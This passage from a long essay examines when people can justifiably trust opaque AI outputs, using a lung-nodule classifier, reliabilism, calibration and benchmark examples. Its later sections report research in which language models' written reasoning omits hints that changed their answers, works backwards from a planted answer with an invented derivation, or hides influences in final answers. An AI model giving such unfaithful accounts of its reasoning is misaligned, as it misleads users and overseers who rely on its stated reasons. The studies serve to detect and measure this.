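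*Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023) gives the best argument for wanting the cause. It points out that a justified belief can be true for a reason unconnected with its justification. If the mark produced the label and the nodule happens to be malignant, the doctor's belief is true, but partly by luck. The paper argues that when a model depends on the wrong features, luck is part of how the belief is formed, even if the model is reliable on average. This is a weakness in relying on a success rate alone, but it shows only that the program must depend on the right features. Engineers could test for that before the hospital bought the program, so the doctor would not need an explanation with every label.

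**Reasons the affected person can contest.** Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, define contestability as providing information that a person can use as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked. The information must show a serious possibility of error, which warrants a review, but it does not have to prove the decision wrong. It need not describe the model's inner workings, or even be an explanation.

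The hospital in the nodule case could send the patient the name and date on the scan. If she was abroad on that date, she can show that somebody has mixed up the files, and the hospital will have to withdraw the label. She can do this without learning what makes a nodule malignant or how the program works. This is the kind of information needed under Smart and colleagues' argument. Huang and Grote make a similar point about a woman whose bank rejects her mortgage application because of an error in its records. The easiest way to find the error is to ask her whether the records are correct.

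Sometimes a person needs to know what led to a prediction before he can contest it. Huang and Grote imagine Yaojun, a vegan, whom a well-tested model predicts to be at high risk of chronic fatigue. The hospital gives him a counterfactual explanation, which describes how a different input would have changed the output. If he had not been vegan, the model would not have classed him as high-risk. The pattern makes sense in general because vegan diets tend to contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron. He can therefore accept that the model is 95% accurate and still argue that he is probably among the 5% it gets wrong.

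He can do this only if he knows a fair amount about iron, anaemia and his own condition, and if he receives the right counterfactual. Many counterfactuals are usually true at once, and an institution that wants to avoid complaints can choose a harmless one. Huang and Grote propose letting people put a limited number of their own "what if" questions to the model, with help from a case worker who knows the field. They admit that this would be expensive. It would also make the explanation only one part of a procedure carried out mostly by people.

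### Heat maps and false rationales

The usual way to explain a label on a medical image is a heat map, which colours the areas that counted most towards the output. Holm discusses the objection that a heat map shows which areas were important but not what about them was important. If the area around a nodule is red, the program may have responded to the nodule's edge, its brightness or a feature radiologists have no word for. The doctor has to guess which, and she will probably choose whatever she already found suspicious. She may then feel that the program has confirmed her reasoning, when the heat map shows only that it relied on the same area she did.

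This objection is strongest when the heat map looks right, because a heat map can't establish that the system's output had a good cause. It can still reveal a bad one. If the map were red over the scanner's mark in the corner of the image, far from the lung, the doctor would know at once that something was wrong.

Holm suggests adding text that names the important features, and says that the right amount of detail depends on who will use it. Text is easier to understand than a red patch, but it can be wrong in ways that a red patch cannot, as the sentence about the jagged edge shows. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) warns that a language model's written reasoning can look like clinical reasoning while leading clinicians away from the evidence about their patient.

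That is an example of the other objection Holm discusses, that explanations made after the fact may be false. He quotes Boris Babic and colleagues, who say that the rationales in such explanations are not necessarily the actual reasons for an output or causally related to it. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin goes further and says that these explanations "must be wrong", because they misrepresent how the opaque model reaches its output. Many of them do simplify. One common method, LIME, hides different parts of an image, records how the model's score changes each time, and fits a formula to the results that is different from, and much simpler than, what the model computed.

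Holm replies that scientists often explain things with simplified models. The ideal gas law treats molecules as points that do not attract one another. This is false of every real gas, yet the law helps people understand why heating a sealed can raises the pressure inside it. Holm argues that if an idealized model can provide a genuine explanation in physics, a simplified model of a network can provide one too.

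This is a good answer to Rudin, since it shows that an explanation can leave things out and still have value. It is a much weaker answer to Babic and colleagues. The gas law simplifies the cause of the pressure, which is the movement of the molecules, but the sentence about the jagged edge names something other than the cause of the label. Even if we accept idealized explanations, that sentence doesn't explain why the program produced its output, though it would still be useful evidence about the nodule.

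Physicists also have good reasons to rely on the gas law. They have tested its predictions, and they know that it becomes inaccurate at high pressures and low temperatures. Hila proposes a comparable test for explanations of AI systems, based on whether they can predict what the system will do next, and says that current methods fail it. Several simplified formulas may also fit the same output equally well, so a good fit does not show that a formula has captured the cause.

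Holm accepts that the real challenge is to produce explanations that meet the standards of well-tested scientific models, and thinks it would be premature to assume that nobody will. Holm may be right, but the Explanation View requires an explanation now. If no method yet meets the standard for the nodule program, the view implies that doctors should not use the program, even for ordering a biopsy and even if it finds cancers they would miss.

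Even if a method did meet the standard, the doctor could not tell from the explanation itself, because a false rationale can look just as convincing as a true one. She would need a validation report showing how the method performed on many outputs whose causes researchers had established in some other way, so she would be trusting the explanations because of their record.

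## Whether a good record covers the case at hand

A validation report describes scans that the nodule program labelled in the past, but the doctor needs to know about the scan in front of her. The program may label 95% of all scans correctly and still do badly on scans like hers. This problem matters to anyone who relies on a record, but it is most serious for reliabilists, who make justification depend on a success rate and so have to say which success rate they mean.

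### One belief, many success rates

Each particular belief is formed only once, so only the type of process that formed it can have a success rate. Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, point out that the process behind any belief belongs to countless types at once. In their example, Smith looks out of a window, sees a maple and believes that there is a maple near the house. She formed this belief by sight, which is fairly reliable. She also formed it from a typically maple-like appearance, which is more reliable still. And because a window pane is a solid obstruction, she identified the species of a tree behind a solid obstruction, which people are generally bad at. Reliabilism implies nothing about whether Smith's belief is justified until somebody specifies which type counts.

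One can easily pick, case by case, whichever type gives the verdict one already wanted. Conee and Feldman compare this to claiming that "the suitable type" of horse wins races, then deciding which horses are suitable by looking at the results. They ask for a general rule that gives plausible verdicts and is really about reliability. A reliabilist could get good verdicts by recognising only two types, "belief based on adequate evidence" and "belief based on inadequate evidence", but that would restate a rival theory.

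Everyday categories do not supply the rule. A quick glance can justify the belief that there is a tree in the yard, but not the belief that it has exactly 4,000 leaves. Scientific categories do not supply it either, because the same event in Smith's brain is an electrochemical, a perceptual and a visual process. Conee and Feldman call the prospects for a solution "worse than bleak".

The nodule program's labels are correct 95% of the time overall but 16% of the time when the label is "malignant", and both rates apply to the doctor's belief that a particular nodule is malignant. So do the program's separate rates for patients of that age and for scans from that machine.

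Conee and Feldman think the problem is fatal to reliabilism, but adopting another theory of justification does not remove the difficulty. A doctor who rejects reliabilism and reasons from the validation record still has to choose which group of past cases to use. Statisticians call this the reference class problem.

### An average that misleads

Suppose 90% of the scans in the validation study were of a common kind, and the program labelled 98% of them correctly. The other 10% came from patients whose lungs were scarred by an earlier illness, and the program labelled only 68% of those correctly. The average is 0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 68% = 95%, the figure in the report.

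Suppose also that 1% of the nodules in each group are malignant and that, within each group, the program does equally well on malignant and benign nodules. For 10,000 patients, the results are:

| | Common scans | Scarred lungs | All scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Correct labels | 8,820 (98%) | 680 (68%) | 9,500 (95%) |
| "Malignant" labels | 266 | 324 | 590 |
| "Malignant" labels that are correct | 88 | 7 | 95 |
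| Chance of cancer, given a "malignant" label | 33% | 2% | 16% |

The patients with scarred lungs make up a tenth of the total but account for 320 of the 500 errors. If the doctor's patient is one of them, a "malignant" label raises the chance of cancer only from 1% to about 2%. A doctor who knew only the average error rate would put the chance at 16%, nearly eight times the real figure. For a patient with an ordinary scan, she would put it at about half the real figure.

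She should therefore use the results for patients like hers, if she can get them. But narrower groups contain fewer cases. With 1,000 scarred lungs in the study, the 68% figure has a margin of error of about three percentage points. If the developers had tested only 200 scans in total, about 20 would have shown scarring, and the margin would be about 20 points. Narrowing the group further, to women over 70 with scarred lungs, might leave no cases.

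### Over what range of inputs

Even if everyone agreed that the relevant type of process was "believing this program", its success rate would depend on which inputs they counted. In *Reliability in Machine Learning*, Grote, Genin and Sullivan describe the philosopher Stefan Buijsman's answer, which is that a process needs to be reliable only over a local range of circumstances.

Buijsman starts by noting that image classifiers do badly if one counts every possible input, because many possible images are meaningless static and most classifiers cannot answer "none of these". Classifiers also make mistakes on realistic pictures. In 2019 Alcorn and colleagues tested a vision model on vehicles turned to different angles. It recognised a school bus and a motor scooter in their usual positions with 100% confidence, but it labelled an overturned bus as a snowplough and a scooter doing a wheelie as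 a parachute. It misclassified 97% of the possible poses.

Vision models have changed a lot since then, so the figure is weak evidence about current ones. Buijsman needs it only as an example of a model that was unreliable over all poses but very reliable over the usual ones. He thinks people could justifiably believe such a model when it identifies an ordinary bus on an ordinary road, so reliabilists must not count the unusual poses against it.

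One could try to get the same result by narrowing the type of process to "believing the model about upright vehicles". Buijsman objects that the user reads the output and believes it in the same way whatever the vehicle's position. And if every factor that affects accuracy can define a new type, types could be narrowed until any true belief counts as justified. For example, someone who multiplies by adding gets 2 × 2 right and every other pair of positive whole numbers wrong, but "adding in order to multiply 2 by 2" is a perfectly reliable process.

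Peter Graham evaluates a process in "normal circumstances", meaning those in which it acquired its function. For a trained classifier, these would presumably resemble its training data. But training data can omit ordinary cases. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that classified faces by gender. Accuracy was around 99% for white men and as low as 65.3% for the group they classified least accurately.

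Buijsman restricts the range of relevant cases in two other ways. The first restriction is by the content of the belief. If the user believes that a picture shows a hammer, the relevant cases are those in which the program outputs "hammer" and those in which it misses a hammer. The second is by input, which may differ from the actual input only in small and plausible ways. The program must also succeed within this range for a non-accidental reason, such as training on similar cases. The gender classifier can then justify a belief about a white man's face, because it is reliable for faces like his, but not a belief about a face from the group it classifies badly.

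The restriction on content lowers the success rate of the doctor's belief from 95% to 16%. Among the 10,000 patients, the program labelled 590 nodules malignant and missed another 5 that were. It was right about 95 of these 595, or 16%. Its thousands of correct "benign" labels raise the overall rate to 95%, but they do not count towards a belief that a nodule is malignant. If the patient's lungs are scarred, the restriction on inputs then lowers the rate to about 2%. The doctor should want these lower figures, which is a good reason to take the proposal seriously.

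Its weak point is the size of the range. Buijsman wants a range large enough that 2 × 2 does not count as a success for adding, but small enough that overturned buses do not count against a model used on ordinary roads. He describes this as a balancing act between examples. Conee and Feldman would suspect him of choosing the range to fit the verdicts, although they allow a rule to be somewhat vague.

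### Telling which range a case is in

If two doctors haven't heard that lung scarring affects the program, then on Buijsman's view the one whose patient has ordinary lungs may be justified in believing the label, while the one whose patient has scarred lungs is not. An externalist can accept this, but the doctors can't use it to decide whether to believe the label, since they have the same report.

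A doctor can sometimes tell whether a program's good record covers the case at hand. Scarring, for example, is visible on a scan, and developers can publish separate results for different scanners, ages and nodule sizes without understanding how the program works. But they can do this only for groups that somebody has thought of.

Scans that look similar to a doctor may also differ in ways that affect the program. Researchers have made image classifiers label a picture of a yellow bus as an ostrich by altering it only slightly. Knowing how a new scan must resemble the old ones requires knowing which features the program uses. The program's opacity is therefore a problem even for someone who thinks a good record is enough reason to trust it.

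People without technical knowledge may badly misjudge which cases an AI system's good record covers. Buijsman cites experiments with a model that predicted house prices better than people could for the types of house in its training data, but worse for other types. Participants who did not know how such models work relied on it more for the types outside its training data.

### Conditions that change

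Grote and colleagues explain that if developers validate a program on a large test set drawn at random from some population, its success rate will probably be close to its accuracy on future cases from that population. This holds only if they don't use the test set to choose or adjust the program. If they keep changing the program until it passes, they have partly fitted it to the test, and its success rate will overstate its accuracy on new cases. Even a perfectly conducted test doesn't guarantee that the program will be as accurate in a different population.

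A hospital's patients can come to differ from those a model was tested on in several ways. Many early symptoms of COVID-19 lost their predictive value as the virus mutated. A model can also change the conditions it predicts, for example when officials use its forecast to decide when to end a lockdown. Some models rely on shortcuts that work in only one place, such as annotations in the margins of medical images.

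Frise (2017), in *The reliability problem for reliabilism*, asks over what period reliabilists should measure reliability. Suppose the nodule program is right about 95% of its first 50,000 scans. The hospital then replaces its scanners, and the program is right about only 60% of the next 1,000. It has still been right 94% of the time over its whole history. The program remains reliable on the account Frise calls Historical Reliability, which counts all outputs up to now, but it may well not be reliable on Proximate Reliability, which counts only outputs near the present. Frise considers several such accounts and argues that each has implausible implications for some beliefs. This problem is separate from the generality problem, because one can decide which type of process matters without deciding which period to measure.

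Recent results are the better guide for the doctor, but there are always fewer of them, and she has to wait for biopsies to learn what they are.

The developers could retrain the program on images from the new scanners, but then the old record would describe a program the hospital no longer uses. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, uses the term "update opacity" for users' inability to see how an update has changed a system. He argues that existing solutions to the black box problem mostly handle it poorly. Developers could explain how the new version's outputs differ from the old one's, keep their published reports up to date, or design updates to be compatible with earlier versions, but he finds risks or serious limitations in each approach. Keeping the tested version avoids update opacity, but that version may become less accurate as the hospital's patients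 and equipment change. A sensible precaution would be to test every update on a fixed set of the hospital's own scans, and to add recent ones regularly.

### True beliefs that are partly luck

So far the doctor's problem has been whether her belief is justified. Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025), in *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity*, argue that a doctor who relies on an opaque system in a high-stakes case lacks knowledge even if the output is correct. Their example is a doctor who uses such a system to predict a patient's risk of recurring breast cancer. He has evidence that the system is reliable. The argument can be set out as follows:

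1. AI systems sometimes malfunction, and because this one is opaque and the doctor cannot check its output, he could not tell if it had malfunctioned here.
2. Therefore, relative to his perspective, his belief could easily be false, despite his evidence that the system is reliable.
3. If the belief is true, he is lucky that it is.
4. Nobody knows something that they are right about only by luck.
5. Therefore he does not know what his patient's risk is.

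Philosophers link luck and knowledge through a safety condition. In Timothy Williamson's formulation, a person's belief is safe from error if there is no close case in which they would hold it falsely. Which cases are close normally depends on the facts, regardless of what the believer knows about them. Schmidt and colleagues propose a version called Safety\*, under which the doctor has knowledge only if, relative to his own perspective, his belief could not easily be false.

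Suppose the nodule program is working perfectly and the scan is of the kind it handles best. The doctor's belief may then be safe in Williamson's sense, because no error was close. But it can still fail Safety\*, because she has no way of knowing this. Schmidt and colleagues also give high stakes as one of their grounds, presumably because a doctor must take even fairly remote errors seriously when they could kill a patient.

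The same reasoning seems to threaten knowledge gained from human experts. When a pathologist reports that a tissue sample is cancerous, the surgeon usually cannot check the slide or retrace the pathologist's judgement. She knows that laboratories occasionally mix up samples, and the stakes are just as high. If she does not know that her patient has cancer, hardly anyone in a modern hospital knows a diagnosis that came from a colleague. Most people would reject Safety\* rather than accept this.

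A defender of the argument could reply that the surgeon has more to go on than a success rate. She can call the pathologist, who may have noticed something odd about the sample. She also has a good idea of how pathologists go wrong, whereas a classifier can fail on a scan that looks routine to everybody. These differences are real, but they come in degrees. A surgeon who receives an unsigned report from a distant laboratory has few of these advantages, and a hospital can supplement a program with second readers and alarms for unusual scans. So the argument works best against a doctor who has only an output and an average success rate to rely on, and is much weaker as an objection to opaque systems in general.

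Even that doctor can recommend a treatment because it will probably work, without knowing that it will. Similarly, most philosophers hold that a person with one ticket in a huge lottery does not know, before the draw, that it will lose, but she is still right to be almost certain of it and would be foolish to spend the prize in advance. But the doctor needs a probability that fits her patient, and an average over everyone may not provide one.

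### Benchmark scores and actual work

A language model's record consists largely of its scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks people use to compare models. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on this index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. For mathematics alone, Astra scored 170, a new high. But for software engineering, Astra scored 164 and Fable scored 167. A programmer who chose by the overall score would have picked the model with the weaker record in software engineering.

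Separate scores help only if the tests resemble the work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives several reasons they may not. Benchmark designers often aim to distinguish new models from older ones, which does not require a comparison with people. They prefer tasks that are easy to grade, but much professional work is hard to grade. Developers also sometimes train a model for a particular benchmark, as a school might coach pupils for an exam.

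Epoch gave models tasks that its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards it applies to people. In October 2026 the leading models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports tests of those two models and four others on Epoch's work. None of the six met the standard for an employee, including the two at the top of Epoch's index.

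A model at the top of the index may therefore still fall short of what Epoch expects of its staff. But these tasks come from one research organisation, and a lawyer cannot tell from them how well a model would do in her office. She would do better to use the same method and test the models on work whose correct result she already knows. Hong and colleagues warn that such testing takes more effort than running a standard benchmark, and she would have to repeat at least some of it for each new version.

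### How sure the system is

A system that gave a suitable confidence level with each answer would save its users much of this trouble. If the nodule program gave 98% confidence for its labels on ordinary lungs and 68% for its labels on scarred ones, the doctor would not need to find out that scarring affects the program's accuracy. Researchers call a system well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that, for example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct.

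Good calibration is not enough, however, because it too can hold on average but fail for some kinds of patient. Suppose the program gave every label a confidence of 95%. It would be perfectly calibrated over the 10,000 patients, since 95% of the labels are correct, but the figure would mislead the doctor about a scarred lung just as the validation report does. The confidence has to vary with the difficulty of the case, and developers need to check its calibration separately for different kinds of patient.

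The vision model that Alcorn and colleagues tested classified a scooter as a parachute with high confidence. A user who relied on that confidence to tell when a picture was outside the model's range would have received no warning.

Language models can express confidence in words as well as numbers. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt, 2026) lists unwarranted confidence among these systems' failures, and cites research in which users treated fluent, confident wording as a sign of credibility even when it did not reflect accuracy. A model's "I'm fairly sure" is also generated text, so before anyone can rely on it, they need a record of how often the model is right when it says this.

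Karnatak and colleagues want systems to have what they call epistemic humility, which means showing the limits of their competence when a user is deciding whether to rely on them. This differs from accuracy, since a system can be right but overstate its certainty, or be wrong but properly mark its answer as unverified. They require the system to tell the user what to do about a warning, and to keep warning her where appropriate if she questions the answer or asks for confirmation. A general disclaimer does not qualify. The same notice under every answer, like the same 95% on every scan, doesn't help her tell which answers to doubt.

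These are standards for designers, and Karnatak and colleagues do not measure how often current models meet them. A system that met them would solve most of the doctor's practical problem. She would learn much more from a "malignant" label with a well-tested confidence of 68% than from the average, provided that the tests were recent and included patients like hers. Such confidence figures would also partly answer Schmidt and colleagues, because the doctor could often tell when an output was doubtful. But a malfunction that corrupts the label may also corrupt the confidence figure, so the hospital would still need radiologists to read some scans without seeing either.

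## Whether a model's stated reasons are its real reasons

A doctor could judge much better whether a program's track record applies to her patient if she knew what its answer depended on. The nodule program outputs only a label, but a language model will give reasons when asked, and many models now write out long reasoning before they answer. These reasons show how the model reached its answer only if they are faithful, meaning that they describe what actually produced it.

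### Planting a hint

Researchers can trace only part of a large model's computation, so they often test faithfulness by introducing a cause themselves. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a different answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint very probably caused the switch. The researchers then check whether the model's reasoning mentions the hint.

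Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes one version, in which Turpin's group reordered the options in a prompt so that the correct one always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that letter, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks. The models never mentioned the pattern in their explanations, and they still gave detailed arguments for the wrong answers it led them to.

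Yanda Chen and colleagues applied the test to reasoning models, which are trained to write out long reasoning before answering. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), they added six kinds of hint to questions from two standard benchmarks. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that acknowledged it, so a reader can't treat length as evidence that the reasoning is faithful.

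Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, used similar hints on twelve models whose weights anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong answer. One hint only moved that answer to the top of the list, and it rarely worked. The results for the other five were:

| Hint | Times it changed the answer | Reasoning acknowledged it |
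|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| A tag in the question's data gives this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |
| All five | 10,276 | 69.7% |

The rates for individual models ran from 39.7% to 89.9%, and a model's size predicted almost none of the difference.

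These percentages depend heavily on how researchers measure them. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study, almost twice its score in Chen's. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, his criterion was broader, and the model may have changed in the meantime. The method of judging also matters, because a model can mention a hint without admitting that the hint changed its answer. For the professor hint, the rate was 53.9% when Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint, but 97.3% under a procedure that began with a keyword search.

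A reader also needs to know how likely it is that a hint changed the answer when the reasoning mentions no hint, which the table does not show. Young's five text hints changed the answer in about 34% of the runs that contained them. If models never mentioned a hint that had no effect, the probability would fall to about 14% in runs where the reasoning did not mention the hint. If they mentioned hints equally often whether or not the hints had an effect, it would stay at 34%. Young classified only the cases in which the hint had worked, so the true figure could be anywhere between these two, or higher.

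The final answer is less informative than the reasoning before it. In a rough keyword search, Young found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young thinks this suggests that models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it in their output. The gap may also arise because final answers are short and nobody asked the models to list their influences. Someone who reads only the final answer will usually not find out about the hint.

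### Incomplete or unfaithful

Barez and colleagues conclude that unverified written reasoning is not enough to explain a model's answer. They require the reasoning to identify all the causally important factors and correctly describe how these led to the answer, but not to report every internal calculation. A hint that changes the answer is a causally important factor.

Barez and colleagues also distinguish worse failures from milder ones. In one case, researchers gave a model a trigonometry problem with the hint "the answer is 4". The model wrote out a derivation that ended in 4, but when the researchers traced its computation, they found that it had worked backwards from the hint and invented an intermediate value of 0.8. Barez and colleagues call this reasoning actively misleading. In another case, a model gave the long side of a triangle as 16 and then, without comment, used the correct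 length of 13. This reasoning is also faulty, but a careful reader can see that something is wrong. A model that takes a memorised shortcut and then describes a sound method has left something out, though its reasoning may still be useful if somebody has validated it.

Many researchers nevertheless treat a model's stated reasoning as a record of what it did. Barez and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 recent papers on such reasoning, and it classified 21.7% as having a method or safety claim that depended on the reasoning being faithful. Among papers on medical AI, 14 out of 35 did.

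Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that the hint test confuses unfaithfulness with incompleteness. Any account in sentences of a computation spread over billions of numbers has to leave most of it out. They gave hints to several open models. In the smaller ones, when the answer changed, the reasoning failed to mention the hint at least 80% of the time. They then tested the models' reasoning in four other ways.

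They replaced the reasoning with three dots to see whether the answer changed. It changed more than 20% of the time in many of their settings, and 60% of the time in one. In those cases, the reasoning had contributed to the answer without mentioning the hint.

They also trained each model to forget one step of its reasoning at a time, then had it answer without writing any reasoning. For every dataset and kind of hint, forgetting a single step changed one small model's answer in at least half of the cases they could test.

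In another test, they took reasoning that a model had written with the hint present and pasted it under the original question, without the hint. For the professor hint, this made the hinted answer more likely in every small model and on every dataset they tried, so some of the hint's influence must have passed through the reasoning. Adding the hint but keeping the reasoning written without it often had an effect of similar size, so some of the influence also bypassed the reasoning.

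Finally, they sampled the reasoning many times and counted how often at least one attempt mentioned the hint. For one small model and the professor hint, the rate approached 90% with 16 attempts. They take this as a sign that the model could report the hint and usually left it out for brevity. But a model that mentioned the hint in only 13% of attempts would also reach about 89% with 16 attempts, and a user normally reads just one. For two of the three hints, extra attempts made little difference in the small models.

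Their automated judge was also poor at recognising mentions of the hint. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. They repeated the three-dots and forgetting tests on reasoning that contained no hint words and reached the same conclusions.

The pasting experiment is good evidence that written reasoning can help to produce an answer, but such reasoning can still mislead its reader. Suppose a doctor describes a nodule to a language model and adds that she suspects cancer. Her remark leads the model to write three paragraphs about jagged edges, and those paragraphs lead it to answer "malignant". Every sentence may be true. But if the model would have agreed with her whatever she suspected, its agreement gives her no independent evidence, and by treating it as a second opinion she would count her own suspicion twice. Zaman and Srivastava would call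 the reasoning incomplete, and Barez and colleagues would call it unfaithful, but the difference hardly matters to her because either way the reasoning omits the cause she needed to know about. She would do better to ask again in a new conversation without mentioning her suspicion.

*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) lends some support to both sides. The study used a tool that separates a model's internal activity into many features, which it treats as concepts. It compared the concepts active when a model answered directly with those active when the model answered after reasoning. Removing the shared concepts made the answer much less likely, while removing the same number of randomly chosen others had almost no effect. So the reasoning tends to engage concepts that the direct answer depends on, much as Zaman and Srivastava would expect.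 But in a case study, the written reasoning did not always mention the important concepts.

### Explanations requested afterwards

Most of these tests concern reasoning that a model writes before its answer. The model calculates the answer from text that includes this reasoning, so the reasoning can be one of the answer's causes. An explanation that a user requests afterwards can't have caused the answer, so it can be faithful only if it correctly reports how the model produced that answer. Claude gave this kind of explanation when it mistakenly claimed to have added 36 and 59 by carrying the one.

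Reasoning written before an answer and explanations written after it require different tests. Researchers can replace the reasoning with dots to see whether the answer depended on it. Deleting a later explanation reveals nothing about the answer, so researchers have to establish the answer's cause by other means and compare it with what the model wrote.

In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) doubt that a model's explanations of its own answers are faithful. They argue that a model generates an explanation by the same process as its answer and has no access to information about that process. Researchers can test whether it has such access, and several groups have tried.

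### Planting a concept

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, inserted concepts directly into the internal activity of Anthropic's models. To find the pattern for a word such as "dust", he recorded a model's activity after the request "Tell me about dust" and subtracted its average activity for other words. He then told the model that a researcher might inject a thought into it and asked whether it detected one. On some trials, he added the pattern while the model processed the question and replied.

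A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought and named it correctly. The report had to come before the model used the word itself, since otherwise it could have worked out the answer by reading its own output. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best settings. It never reported an injected thought in 100 trials without an injection. In one failed trial, Lindsey injected "ocean", and the model denied any injected thought but added that the ocean remained calm.

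In another experiment, closer to asking a model to explain itself afterwards, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's side of a conversation and then asked about it. The model called it an accident. But when he also injected the concept of bread into its activity before that point, the model accepted the word as intentional, even though he had planted the intention. Its account of its earlier output therefore depended on its earlier internal activity as well as on the text.

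Lindsey stresses that this ability is unreliable, and that even a successful reply may include invented details about what the thought felt like. The two most capable models he tested did best, so newer models may do better than Opus 4.1, which is now more than a year old.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, object that a model could pass such a test by detecting only that something is unusual. They could not run the experiment on Claude, so they used open models. They also added a condition in which they left the model's activity alone and wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B had behaved much like Claude in the original test, but they also often reported an injected thought when only the prompt had been changed. When Singh and colleagues offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a third option, neither model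 could reliably tell the two kinds of interference apart.

This objection explains why a model might report detecting something. It explains less well how Claude could name the concept, although an injected pattern for "dust" may simply make Claude more likely to output the word "dust".

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, asked models for a more specific report and looked for the mechanism behind it. They listed ten words, altered a model's activity at one of them or at none, and asked the model which it was. Three open models named the right word in 44% to 66% of the altered trials, where guessing would give 10%. When nothing had been altered, they answered "none" in 63% to 89% of trials. The study used only concepts on which each model had already done well, so these rates are higher than they would be for concepts in general.

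They then traced the answers to two small groups of attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in the text to another. "Gate" heads mainly affected whether the model reported a change, and "router" heads mainly affected which word it named. In one experiment, they copied the gate heads' output from a trial where they had altered one word and the router heads' output from a trial where they had altered another. The models named the router heads' word in about 38% to 40% of trials and the gate heads' word in 3% to 5%. Zou and colleagues count detecting an anomaly as introspection if the report depends on the internal change through an internal route. Singh and colleagues want evidence that the model represents its own states as such, so the two teams partly disagree about what introspection is.

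Even a correct report of where a model's activity was altered may be weaker evidence of introspection than it seems. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, altered a model's activity at one of nine sentences and trained a simple classifier to tell which one from the activity at the end of the prompt. Early in the model's training, the classifier was right 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were no better than chance. By the end of training, the model was right 89.6% of the time. The classifier did better than chance even on an untrained network. A large artificial disturbance evidently leaves an obvious trace, and a model could learn to report it without being able to report much else.

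So it is no longer safe to assume that a model has no access to its own workings. But in these experiments the researchers did not ask a model why it had given an ordinary answer, and the causes of such an answer are probably much harder for it to detect than a disturbance made several times larger than the normal activity.

### Training models to explain themselves

Some researchers have tried to train models to give faithful explanations, and the main difficulty is finding correct ones to train on. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, by Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), gets them by experiment. The researchers gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, multiple-choice questions with a hint attached, then removed the hint and recorded whether and how the answer changed. They trained a copy of the model to predict the result. On new questions, the trained copy gave a completely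 correct account 83.4% of the time, compared with 8.9% for the untrained model.

Llama-3.1-8B, a different model also trained to predict these facts about Qwen, was right only 58.1% of the time. This suggests that Qwen used some access to its own workings that an outsider lacks. But training changes a model, so the trained copy of Qwen was describing the original Qwen, not itself.

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) reports that models trained only to detect influences on their decisions still failed to mention them when asked to explain those decisions. The researchers therefore rewarded the explanations directly. In one example, a model is asked why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report, and it answers that he wanted to be helpful. The researchers insert the word "secretly", and the model now answers that he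 wanted to take the credit. They then ask it to explain its answer. The model earns a reward if it mentions an inserted word that changed its answer, or if it leaves out one that didn't.

The score was the correlation between whether an insertion influenced the model and whether the model mentioned it. It is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if the model mentions exactly the insertions that mattered. For hints such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", training raised the score from near zero to 0.664 in one model and 0.607 in another. The insertion had mattered in half of the test cases, so a score of 0.664 means the model was right about 83% of the time, if it omitted insertions that mattered as often as it mentioned ones that didn't.

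The training carried over well to new sets of questions but poorly to new kinds of influence. A model trained on inserted words scored only 0.178 on hints about a teacher's opinion, and the other combinations did no better. Training also made the explanations shorter. Cheah and colleagues recorded which insertions mattered before training began, and the models' decisions may have shifted since then, so the scores are harder to interpret.

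*Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) trains models on constructed explanations that are more likely to be judged faithful, because fully faithful ones are unavailable. This risks teaching a model to give explanations that pass the test for faithfulness even if they aren't faithful. Zaman and Srivastava warn of a similar risk in training models to mention artificial hints.

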